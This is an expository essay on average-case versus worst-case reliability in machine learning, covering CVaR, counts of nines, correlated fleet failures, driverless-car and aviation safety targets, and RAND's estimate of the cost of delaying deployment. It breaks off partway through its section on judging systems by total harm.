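# Average-Case and Worst-Case Performance in Machine Learning, and the Reliability That Safety-Critical Use Requires

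## Average error, rare failures and how reliability is counted

In machine learning, developers build software by fitting it to examples instead of writing every rule by hand. The resulting model takes an input, such as a camera image or a typed question, and returns an output, such as a label, a steering command or a paragraph of text. Developers mostly judge a model by its average performance across many inputs, which is fine for sorting holiday photos. But in driving, medicine or industrial control, a single bad output can do more damage than thousands of good ones make up for, and a high average does not show how often such outputs occur or how much harm they do. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, and language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made this an everyday practical problem.

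Certification in aviation and nuclear power requires designers to quantify rare failures and their consequences, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues describe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). People who build AI agents (language models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) usually report a mean success rate instead.

### Average loss

To score a model, an evaluator needs a loss, a number for how bad each output is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the average loss the error rate. Write $h$ for the model, $X$ for an input, $Y$ for the correct answer, $\ell$ for the loss, and $P$ for the distribution of inputs, meaning how often each one turns up. The usual yardstick, as Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, is the expected loss:

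$$\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(X),Y)]$$

Average-case performance is the sum of a model's losses on all possible inputs, with each loss multiplied by how often that input occurs. Nobody can run a model on every possible input, so practitioners take the average over held-back test data. *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails* (2020) describes this average as the empirical counterpart of the theoretical quantity.

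Average accuracy weights each failure by how often the input occurs, so rare failures barely change it. A model that always fails on an input that occurs once in a million loses 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy. The guarantees of standard learning theory concern the gap between the average loss on the training data and the expected loss, and *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) points out that they leave the risk of rare disasters uncontrolled.

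The average also depends on $P$, which can change. Researchers call a difference between the inputs a model learned from and those it receives in use a distribution shift. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives an example from drone racing. A drone that had learned to fly by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers altered the track slightly, the human champions won easily. The drone's average was still accurate for the old track, but it did not measure performance on the altered one.

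### Three things called the worst case

"Worst case" has at least three meanings in this field, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes people mean a rare event that arises by itself, such as a mattress lying across a motorway at night. A tail failure is a failure of this sort, rare under normal use and often severe. With $L$ for the loss on a randomly drawn input, the plainest measure is the probability that the loss passes some threshold $t$ that counts as serious:

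$$\Pr(L > t)$$

Others mean the kind of input on which the model does worst. A program that reads X-rays might be right 97% of the time overall and 70% of the time on images from one make of scanner. If $G$ is the group an input belongs to, the quantity of interest is the highest average loss in any group,

$$\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}[L \mid G=g],$$

and its counterpart for accuracy is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Nothing here need be rare. The scanner could supply a fifth of all the images.

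Security researchers usually have an attacker in mind, someone who picks the input in order to make the model fail. In the common formulation the attacker may add any change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$, for example a faint pattern laid over a photograph:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(h(X+\delta),Y)\Big]$$

When an attacker supplies the bad input, how often it occurs in nature no longer matters. Developers can train a model against such changes, which is called adversarial training, but Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argued in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that this is often too conservative and worsens performance on ordinary inputs. They proposed requiring robustness to most changes instead of all of them, and got a better balance between robustness and ordinary performance on three standard sets of small images. This is a sensible trade when the changes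 occur naturally, but it offers less assurance against a determined attacker.

### Between the mean and the maximum

The mean gives rare disasters almost no weight. The maximum has the opposite fault: for nearly any system, someone can imagine an input that ends in catastrophe, so the maximum is the same for all of them. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between the two. It is the average loss over the worst fixed share $\tau$ of cases, for example the worst 1%. On a sample of $N$ cases an evaluator sorts the losses and averages the largest $\tau N$. The exact definition is

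$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L)=\min_{v}\Big\{v+\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-v)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(L-v)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $v$, or zero if it does not. The best $v$ turns out to be the cut-off at which the worst share begins. With $\tau=1$ the formula gives the ordinary mean, and as $\tau$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the maximum.

*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, restated here with losses rather than scores. A system has a loss of 1 in 4% of runs, a loss of 0.5 in 8%, and no loss in the other 88%. Its mean loss is 0.08 and its maximum loss is 1. The worst 10% of runs are the 4% with a loss of 1 and another 6% with a loss of 0.5, so CVaR at that level, the mean loss over those runs, is (0.04 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.5) / 0.10, or 0.7.

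CVaR at the 10% level is an upper bound on the average loss of every group that makes up at least a tenth of all inputs, including groups nobody thought to list. Smaller groups can have a higher average loss. The bound follows from a result noted by Löhr and colleagues, that CVaR equals the highest average loss that reweighting the inputs can produce when no input gets more than $1/\tau$ times its natural weight. Measuring loss only on a group that makes up a tenth of all inputs multiplies that group's weight by ten, which is the most that CVaR at the 10% level allows.

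Evaluators already use the measure on language models. *SHARP* (2026), a method for scoring the social harms of model outputs, takes the average over the worst 5% of prompts as its main safety comparison. (It writes this as level 0.95, counting from the other end. Both conventions are common.)

Bourigault and colleagues prove that when failures of any kind are rarer than the share of worst runs that CVaR averages, CVaR is a constant multiple of the mean loss, so it ranks systems as the mean would. For example, if a system fails in one run in a thousand and the evaluator looks at the worst 1% of runs, that 1% contains every failure and otherwise only perfect runs, so CVaR is exactly a hundred times the mean loss. To learn more than the mean shows, the evaluator has to choose a share smaller than the failure rate or include the severity of each failure in the loss.

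Training a model to minimise CVaR also has a drawback, because the best forecast may no longer match the true odds. If the true odds of two outcomes are 80 to 20, the best forecast under an ordinary scoring rule is also 80 to 20. In an example from Löhr and colleagues, a tail-focused objective makes the best forecast about 61 to 39, because shifting probability towards the unlikely outcome reduces the loss if it happens. To make this shift correctly, the model needs the true odds, which are hardest to estimate in the tail.

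### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose a clinic is choosing between two programs that sort patients' messages, each of which handles 99% of them correctly. Program A missends a random 1% of messages of every kind to a general inbox, where a clerk forwards them within minutes. Program B makes mistakes only on messages that describe chest pain, which make up 1% of the total. It sends all of these to the billing office, where they may sit for days. Suppose also that each mistake by A causes 1 unit of harm and each mistake by B causes 1,000.

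| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 99% | 0% |
| CVaR, worst 1%, every error counted as 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 1%, errors counted by harm | 1 | 1,000 |
| Average harm per message | 0.01 | 10 |
| Chance that a second try also fails | 1% | 100% |

Over 10,000 messages each program makes 100 mistakes. The harm is 100 units for A and 100,000 for B.

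Accuracy fails to separate the programs because it counts every error equally, not simply because it is an average. The average harm per message differs between them by a factor of a thousand. But to calculate it, somebody must know how much harm each error does and must have seen the chest-pain messages.

Running A twice and comparing the answers exposes nearly all of its mistakes, but B gives the same wrong answer every time. Once someone has noticed B's failure, though, it is easy to fix with a rule that sends any mention of chest pain to a nurse. This predictability is useful, and Rabanser and colleagues include it among the things a single accuracy figure leaves out. But a system can be entirely consistent and still be dangerous. Their measure of outcome consistency, the average of $(2\hat p-1)^2$ where $\hat p$ is the success rate on repeated runs of one task, is 0.96 for A and 1, the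 maximum, for B.

For that reason they score safety separately, using a formula from classical risk analysis in which risk is the probability of a failure times its expected severity. Better training may lower the probability, while a clerk, a speed limit or a confirmation step lowers the severity without changing the model. The textbook chapter *Safety* also distinguishes safety from giving correct outputs, and defines a safe system as one that prevents accidents.

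Severity is hard to put on a scale, though. Rabanser and colleagues give a minor violation a weight of 0.25 and a grave one a weight of 1, so the worst thing an agent can do counts four times as much as a minor violation. With weights like these, Programs A and B would score 0.9975 and 0.99. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the rest would hide the rare cases that matter. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 through two sets of agent tasks, five times per task. Across those releases, accuracy climbed but the overall reliability score rose only a little.

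### Nines, exposure and long tasks

Reliabilities of 99.9% and 99.99% look similar, but the first means ten times as many failures. Engineers therefore count nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine divides the failure rate by ten. For a failure probability $p$, the number of nines is $-\log_{10} p$, which can be fractional. The textbook section *Nines of Reliability* compares two improvements of one percentage point. Going from 62% to 63% reliability gains 0.012 nines, while going from 98% to 99% gains 0.301, about 25 times as much. If a single failure is fatal, each additional nine makes the expected lifetime ten times longer.

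How many nines are enough depends on exposure, the number of chances to fail. With $N$ chances and a failure probability $p$ at each, the expected number of failures is

$$N \times p.$$

The chance of at least one failure takes another step. Each chance passes safely with probability $1-p$. If the chances are independent, all $N$ pass safely with probability $(1-p)^N$, and so the chance of one or more failures is

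$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

At a failure rate of 1% and 100 chances, the expected number of failures is 1 and the chance of at least one is 63%. When $N \times p$ is small, the expected number and the chance of at least one failure are nearly equal. *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities* (2021) gives the example of taking a one-in-a-million risk twice, which is almost exactly a two-in-a-million risk. For two rolls of a die, using $N \times p$ as the probability gives a 33% chance of rolling at least one 1, when the true figure is 31%. For two coin flips, it gives a 100% chance of at least one tails, when the true figure is 75%.

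Even a very low failure rate can produce many failures when a system is used heavily. Language models answer billions of queries a day, so *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) concludes that even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. At a billion queries a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query happens about a thousand times daily. A failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per query has a 63% chance of happening at least once on any given day.

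Aviation engineers work backwards from the same arithmetic. The US target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years log about ten million hours. If the design has a hundred separate ways to fail catastrophically, and each meets the target, about one catastrophe can be expected over the fleet's life.

Long tasks are exposure in another form. An agent that books a trip or repairs a program takes many steps, and if any wrong step ruins the result, all of them must succeed. Let $s$ be the success rate per step, so that $s=1-p$. A task of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability

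$$s^n.$$

At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time, and the odds fall below even after 69 steps.

| Success per step | Nines | Expected failures in a million steps | Chance that all 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 2 | 10,000 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 100 | 99% |

The last column may be misleading because it assumes that no error is recoverable, and many are. Code7700's *Aircraft Reliability* gives the example of a bicycle that is "63 percent reliable" when the reliabilities of its parts are multiplied, although a rider with a nail in the tyre can often keep going. The formula also assumes that steps fail independently. If an agent always fails at one type of task and never at the others, as Program B does, then 99% of its long tasks may succeed where the formula gives 37%. The expected number of failures,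 $N \times p$, is the same whether or not they cluster, but a hundred failures in one afternoon may be a much worse problem than a hundred spread over a year.

### The human driver as a baseline

For driving, the obvious comparison is with human drivers. The latest full-year figures come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. The count includes pedestrians and anyone else who dies within 30 days of a crash. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) gives a newer estimate of 1.02 for January to June 2026. But the rate is regularly lower in the first half of the year than in the second (1.05 against 1.15 in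 2025), so 1.10 is the better baseline for now.

That is one death in about 91 million miles, or almost exactly eight nines per mile. The blogger alyssavance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, assumed 100 decisions per mile and calculated roughly one fatal error in ten billion decisions, or ten nines. A commenter, ArthurB, objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile, since they can correct most mistakes with the next decision. He was right, so the per-decision figure is less certain than the per-mile figure. A model's error rate per image and a driver's death rate per mile are measured in different units, so they can't be compared directly.

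The national rate is an average over drunk and sober drivers, old and new cars, and motorways and farm roads. In 2025, state rates ranged from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. Even with eight nines of reliability per mile, more than 36,000 people died that year, because Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles.

People who agree on this arithmetic still disagree about deployment. Some hold that a safety-critical system must be close to perfect, even in rare cases, before anyone relies on it. Others would deploy it once it does less total harm than people doing the same task, however strange its remaining failures look. Still others expect every model to fail sometimes and focus on designing the system around it so that a wrong output seldom causes an accident.

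## The case for near-perfect reliability before deployment

People who want near-perfect reliability before deployment ask that a machine fail as rarely as competent people or certified equipment before it works unsupervised in a job where mistakes kill. They think machine learning's failure rate is still several orders of magnitude too high. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told a webinar that his field has mostly looked at average accuracy, "whereas in safety-critical systems we're worried about the worst-case accuracy", as Frueh (2025) reported in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*. Holders of this view mostly use "worst case" to mean rare events that arise by themselves, such as a pedestrian whom the cameras miss, rather than inputs chosen by an attacker.

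### Human reliability as the standard

In the 2022 essay where she estimated human drivers' reliability at ten nines per decision, alyssavance asked why self-driving cars seemed stuck in testing while image and text models advanced quickly. Google had started its driving project four years before AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and thirteen years after starting it still had no large-scale service. She argued that benchmarks "judge models by average-case performance", while driving and many other jobs "require matching human worst-case performance". A benchmark can hardly measure reliability that high. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images, and a handful are ambiguous, so scores reach at most about 99.9%.

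To estimate how reliable people are, she counted the disasters in an activity, guessed how many chances there had been for one, and divided. Here are four of her estimates, reworked:

| Activity | Chances to fail | Serious failures | Rate per chance | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 100 decisions per mile | 1 death per 100 million miles | 1 in 10 billion | 10 |
| Commercial flying | 40 million flights a year, 100 chances each | about 4 fatal crashes a year | 1 in 1 billion | 9 |
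| Serving at McDonald's | 70 million customers a day | about 10 racist incidents a year | 1 in 2.6 billion | 9.4 |
| Cosmetic surgery | 200 chances per operation | 1 death per 300,000 operations | 1 in 60 million | 7.8 |

The essay's percentages for driving and flying each have one nine too many. A failure rate of one in ten billion means 99.99999999% reliability, which has ten nines, but the essay has eleven.

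A tenfold error in any of these guesses changes the result by only one nine. If a driver makes one potentially fatal decision per mile instead of 100, the estimate falls from ten nines to eight. The McDonald's figure assumes that there is one news story a year and that reporters cover a tenth of all incidents. If they cover one in a thousand, the staff's reliability is 7.4 nines. All of these figures are well above the 99.997% that the essay gives for the text models of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

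It is less clear whether the nines measure people alone or the whole system they work in. One commenter, Ivan Vendrov, objected that classifying things correctly and avoiding catastrophe are different skills, since a driver who can't make sense of something ahead will slow down. Another, avturchin, remembered reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes and have time to correct it. If that is roughly right, pilots alone fall far short of nine nines, and the figure reflects the pilot together with the aircraft, the procedures and the time available to recover. A third commenter gave road and vehicle engineers part of the credit for the driving figure. JBlack replied to a similar point about surgery that the source of the reliability makes no difference to the choice between people and machines. If people are reliable only inside a framework of training and procedure, and a machine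 can't use that framework, then people are still the safer choice.

The essay's starting point is now out of date, because Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel and has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. No single model in the car needed ten nines to achieve this. As the essay noted, self-driving systems put several models inside a larger framework, and Waymo also has remote staff who help when the software is uncertain. But deaths are much rarer than injuries, so Waymo's record is weaker evidence of whether it matches the eight nines per mile that human drivers achieve in avoiding fatal crashes.

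### The march of nines

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, used the phrase "march of nines" to explain why it takes so long to turn a demonstration into a product. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and after that "every single nine is the same amount of work". Karpathy said that a truck at Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself in 1986, and that when an early Waymo car gave him a faultless ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, he thought the product was close.

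Put as a formula, if each nine costs an amount of work $c$ and the failure rate starts at $p_0$, then after work $W$ it is

$$p(W)=p_0\times 10^{-W/c}.$$

The evidence for this is thin. Karpathy recalled that Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there, but said he did not know the exact number. He did not say whether he was counting per mile, per trip or per driver intervention. Two or three nines in five years is one every 20 to 30 months, but that estimate is too rough to show whether the later nines took more effort than the earlier ones. A company whose fleet and budget are growing could pass nines at a steady pace even if each one took more effort than the last. The 2022 essay also states, without data, that each extra nine typically takes another unit of engineering effort. This claim is best treated as a rule of thumb among engineers.

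Reaching high reliability could take more or less work than it would if every nine took the same amount. If engineers discover a failure only when a car encounters it, a failure ten times rarer takes ten times as many miles to find. Each nine then takes ten times as much work as the one before, and three nines take 111 units of work instead of 3. The work could also be less, because Patel suggested that engineers spent much of the decade on basic perception and common sense, which today's large models supply from the start. A car that already understands what a person waving at traffic wants does not need special training for it. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because he thought these models still had many gaps.

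He thinks production code also needs many nines of reliability, because a mistake in it can leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Patel had estimated that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, and pointed out that a coding agent works so fast that it would complete the equivalent of seven years' work much sooner.

### Edge cases and heavy tails

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks the list of remaining failures is practically endless, so engineers could not work through it. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. His team once found that a perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had no rain and no construction zones.

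Unfamiliar situations are often new combinations of familiar things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. But if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour here depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

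Koopman compares severe crashes to winning lottery tickets. Someone who studied the results of a million Powerball tickets would probably see no prize of a million dollars or more, although those prizes matter most. Driving has a heavy tail, a huge number of rare events whose combined probability is too large to ignore.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to fix case by case. Suppose there are a million kinds of odd situation, and each occurs once per billion miles. A car then meets one every thousand miles on average. A fleet that drives 100 million miles will meet about a tenth of the kinds. Even if engineers fix all of those, a car will still meet an unfixed one about every 1,100 miles. Retraining may also fail to fix even a known problem. Koopman cites a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects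 it is hard to work out which data will correct bad behavior when a single learned system handles everything from camera to steering.

*What's hard about long tails* has a more extreme version of the argument. A fire insurer takes in $2.5 million a month, and after every big fire it finds a way to prevent that sort of fire. The yearly $5 million claims disappear, then the $25 million claims that came once a decade, until 95% of fires are gone. In the model, the probability density of a claim of size $x$ falls as $x^{-k}$ with $1<k\le 2$. The probabilities then add up to a finite total, but the average claim is infinite:

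$$\int_1^\infty x^{-k}\,dx<\infty,\qquad \int_1^\infty x\cdot x^{-k}\,dx=\infty.$$

The insurer still expects to go broke, because the fires it has not yet seen account for most of its expected losses. Commenters objected that an insurer can't owe more than the value of what it insures. The essay's author agreed that the size of real losses usually has a limit, but said the difficulty comes from the number of unrelated rare events, which is also Koopman's point.

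Both arguments are weakest in assuming that each repair fixes only one kind of failure. One commenter argued that a system good at generalising would also handle rare cases well, or would at least learn as it went along. Nobody has settled how far this holds for driving.

Koopman would also accept less than perfection, provided companies catch enough edge cases that the public will tolerate the risk from the rest. He thinks that is at least a decade away, if it can be done at all. Until then, he thinks robotaxis will need remote assistants to work outside narrow limits. But an assistant can help only if the car requests help when it needs it, and learned models tend to be over-confident in situations they were not trained for.

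### The gap that safety engineers see

The National Academies report of 2025 put the gap in figures. Its committee noted that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while critical subsystems can have failure rates below $10^{-9}$. The committee called this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". (The printed success rate, 99.99999999%, again has a nine too many. Frueh gives the correct figure, 99.9999999%.)

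The committee has other reasons besides the error rate. Nobody can trust a learned model on inputs outside its training data, and with video or laser scans it is hard to define what the data cover. Current methods are poor at recognising that an input is unfamiliar. Engineers can't inspect a large network for gaps as they would ordinary software, and small deliberate changes to an image can still fool it.

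However, 5% and $10^{-9}$ can't be compared directly, because the first is errors per image and the second is failures per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If every misread image caused an accident, a target of $10^{-9}$ per hour would require more than thirteen nines of reliability per image. In practice, a car's camera captures the same pedestrian in dozens of images and one misreading rarely matters, so the requirement per image is far looser. There is still a gap between current and required reliability, but its size can't be calculated from a benchmark score.

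The committee also treats safety as a matter of degree. It defines a system as safe when its risk is below what society tolerates, and it observes that the Wright brothers accepted more risk than anyone would in aviation today. The immediate advice of its chair, George Pappas, was to put safety filters and guardrails around learned components. So the committee supports a strict safety standard for the finished system but doubts that a learned component will ever meet it alone.

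In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) bases a policy proposal on this argument. He wants guarantees that a model is both accurate and consistent before it is used in a safety-critical system. He cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who contrasts the 30 years of military research behind drones with the lack of any such period for generative AI. He proposes spending $1.5 billion over five years on neuro-symbolic systems, which combine learned networks with explicit rules and knowledge. This research may not succeed, and the systems are not yet a ready alternative. The National Academies committee found that they do well mainly in simulation and struggle with new tasks.

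### The break-even failure rate

How many nines a job needs depends on what a failure costs compared with a success. Let each success be worth $v$, let each failure cost $L$, and let $p$ be the probability of failure. If nobody checks the output, the average gain per use is

$$(1-p)\,v-p\,L \;=\; v-p\,(v+L),$$

which is positive only when

$$p<\frac{v}{v+L}.$$

Suppose a program drafts routine emails, and a good draft saves a dollar's worth of time while a bad one costs four dollars to fix. The program is worth using as long as it fails less than 20% of the time, which is a lower standard than one nine (90% reliability). If a robotaxi ride is worth $10 to the passenger and a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the service is worth using only if it causes fewer than about one death per million trips.

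| Use | Value of a success | Cost of a failure | Break-even failure rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email | $1 | $4 | 1 in 5 | 0.7 |
| A robotaxi trip | $10 | $10 million | 1 in 1 million | 6 |
| An hour's flight with 200 people | $10,000 | $2 billion | 1 in 200,000 | 5.3 |

The formula explains why a failure rate that suits one product would be reckless in another, but it isn't enough to justify requiring near-perfect reliability. At the 2025 US death rate, there is about one death for every nine million ten-mile trips with a human driver, which is a ninth of the break-even rate in the table. At break-even, harm cancels the whole benefit of the service, so a sensible operator would want a failure rate far below it.

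The sum also leaves out who bears the losses. A pedestrian gets none of the $10. An average also counts a thousand small losses the same as one ruinous loss with the same total, though a company may survive only the small ones. In the discussion under *What's hard about long tails*, the author gave the example of Knight Capital, then the largest high-frequency trader in US shares. On 1 August 2012, somebody accidentally connected a generator of random test orders to the real market. The firm fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, but it did not survive the losses.

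The public may set a stricter limit for machines than this implies. Schneier (2025) observed in *AI vs. Human Drivers* that people treat a death caused by a computer driver differently from one caused by a human, though he expects this to change with experience.

### Targets in aviation and industry

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States, sets lower permitted failure rates for more severe failures. Under the guidance in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that significantly reduces safety margins should have a probability of no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour. The limit is about one in ten million for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and about one in a billion for a catastrophic failure, which means several deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft.

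If an aircraft had a hundred ways of failing catastrophically, each at that last limit of one in a billion per hour, its total risk would still be one in ten million per hour, 50 times lower than the break-even rate for the flight in the table. Aviation's target therefore reflects a judgement about what the public will accept, rather than the break-even rate.

Meeting the numerical target is not enough, because the regulation also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. The FAA warns that a calculation alone generally can't establish that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough, because the inputs are too uncertain. For complex software, the agency relies heavily on a disciplined development process, with checks on requirements, design and implementation. This approach suits machine learning poorly, because developers don't write specifications for things like what a pedestrian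 looks like.

The main industrial standard is IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems and has four levels of integrity. The National Academies committee suggested traffic lights as an example of level 1 and electronic flight controls as an example of level 4. For a system used only in emergencies, such as a shut-off valve, the measure is the probability that it fails each time it is needed. At level 4 this must be between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, according to the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024). For a system that works continuously, or is needed in an emergency more than once a year, the measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. At level 4 this is between one in a billion and one in 100 million.

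The per-demand and per-hour ranges give nearly the same protection, even though their numbers differ widely. The instrument maker PR electronics puts the dividing line between them at one demand a year, or one every 8,760 hours. A valve that faces one demand a year and fails once in 10,000 demands lets an accident through about once in 88 million hours, which is close to the upper limit for continuous operation. Level 4 therefore means four to five nines of reliability per demand, or eight to nine per hour.

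### Copies that fail together

Engineers usually reach such figures by combining parts, so that one can fail while another still works. This is effective only if the parts fail independently. The 61508 Association gives the example of a system that protects a pipe from high pressure by closing either of two valves. At the failure rates it uses, one valve tested yearly would fail about once in every hundred times it was needed. Two valves that failed independently would both fail about once in 8,000 times. But the calculation assumes that a tenth of failures have a common cause, such as faulty maintenance, that disables both valves together. The pair then fails about once in 950 times, and common causes account for nine-tenths of the pair's failures.

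Copies of one model share far more than a tenth of their causes of failure. They have the same parameters, so they make the same mistake when given the same input, apart from any randomness built into the output. Two cars never see exactly the same street, but if the training data lacked a kind of scene, it lacked it for every car in the fleet. Human drivers share fewer causes of failure because they learned on different roads from different teachers, and one may be alert when another is tired.

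Suppose 1,000 vehicles meet the same unusual event and each has a 1% chance of handling it badly. With independent drivers, about ten go wrong, give or take three. With perfect copies in the same situation, there is a 99% chance that none goes wrong and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number is ten either way. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of $N$ vehicles, the variance in the number of failures is

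$$N\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big].$$

A correlation of just 0.1 raises the typical spread from about 3 vehicles to about 32.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic signals out of action, and a number of Waymo cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on. According to Carchidi, the sudden, widespread failures appear to have overwhelmed the company's remote staff. Waymo had staffed this backup for cars that get stuck one at a time, but the power cut stopped many at once. Koopman wants operators to plan for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes.

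Correlated failures make a strong case for extra nines of reliability. Cars that run the same model share its blind spots, so a flaw that would endanger one car if a human driver had it can endanger the whole fleet. A second copy of the model is also a poor check on the first. A car that relied on one model to detect pedestrians, with no independent backup, would therefore not meet aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. However, one incident doesn't show how strongly failures are correlated in general. People also fail together, in fog or on icy roads, and a single software update can repair a whole fleet overnight.

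### Useful tools that fail often

One objection is that people get a great deal of value from unreliable things. A commenter on *What's hard about long tails* pointed out that the big technology companies write buggy software, fix problems as they come up, and have built enormous businesses that way. The author agreed, but replied that those products don't need to be highly reliable, and that lawsuits would have closed the companies years ago if even one in a hundred of their bugs had killed somebody. The break-even formula also implies that most software doesn't need high reliability, because its $L$ is small. Karpathy similarly distinguishes casual programming projects, which can tolerate errors, from production code, which often can't.

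The commenter then offered a model in which a product's value jumps once its failure rate falls below some threshold. The product might win 1% of its potential market with a failure rate of 0.1%, half with 0.01%, and nearly all with 0.001%. The figures are invented but fit ordinary experience. The commenter would not use Google Docs if it had a 0.1% chance of failing to save his work, even though losing a document is not deadly. The threshold differs from job to job, and ordinary testing and repair can reach it in some jobs. This is a fair limit on the case for near-perfect reliability, which is strongest where failures are deadly and nobody can catch them.

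An unreliable system can also be valuable in part of a dangerous job. Cruise control and automatic emergency braking are useful without handling every rare event, because a driver is still there. They are much less valuable than a car that frees commuters from driving, but such a car has to handle rare events itself. The 2022 essay gives an example from its author's work on the McDonald's drive-through, where the team did not let its language model generate any text. People approved every spoken line in advance, and engineers built the dialogue by hand.

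## The case for judging systems by total harm compared with people

While a society waits for near-perfect machines, people keep doing the dangerous job, and some of them die. Those who judge systems by total harm would therefore deploy a machine as soon as it does less damage than the people it replaces. They argue that total harm already includes rare disasters, because it is an average weighted by severity.

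For driving, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the sum. For each traffic situation $i$, engineers multiply its exposure $e_i$ (how often it arises), the probability $p_i$ that it leads to a crash, and the severity $s_i$ of the result. Then they add up all the situations the car will face:

$$R=\sum_i e_i\,p_i\,s_i$$

A freak accident counts toward total harm like any other accident, by its probability multiplied by its severity. Suppose human drivers cause 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles and a driverless fleet causes 0.3 in ordinary crashes. Suppose the fleet also has a bizarre fault that kills ten people once every five billion miles. The fault adds 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, for a total of 0.5. Over the 3.3 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year, keeping these cars off the road because of the fault would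 mean about 36,000 deaths instead of 16,500. But the safer fleet would also have 660 ten-death crashes a year, nearly two a day, which would very likely alarm the public.

Aviation's targets fit this reasoning fairly well. The FAA wants a failure that kills everyone on board to be about a hundred times rarer than one that kills a few people. If the first kills 200 and the second kills two, the expected deaths from each are about the same.

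Engineers use the term "positive risk balance" for the rule that an automated car should carry less risk of injury and death than a state-of-the-art car with a human driver. Regulators also use human performance as the baseline in United Nations Regulation 157 and the European Union's 2022 rules on automated driving, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025).

### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

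The best-known attempt to quantify the effect of waiting for safer driverless cars is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND. They compared three policies for the United States, which would allow the cars on sale once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model that calculates deaths each year with and without driverless cars, based on the user's assumptions. These include how fast total driving grows, how safe ordinary cars become, when driverless cars arrive and how quickly they spread. They also include whether driverless cars make people travel more, how safe the cars are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The model is meant for exploring these assumptions rather than forecasting deaths.

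The researchers ran 500 combinations. The 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all of them over 15 years and in all of them over 30 years, often by more than half a million, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). At best, waiting saved about as many lives, and only if the cars improved quickly without wide deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

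RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of the scenarios in detail:

| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, against human drivers | 10% better | about 90% better |
| Year the cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year they account for 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
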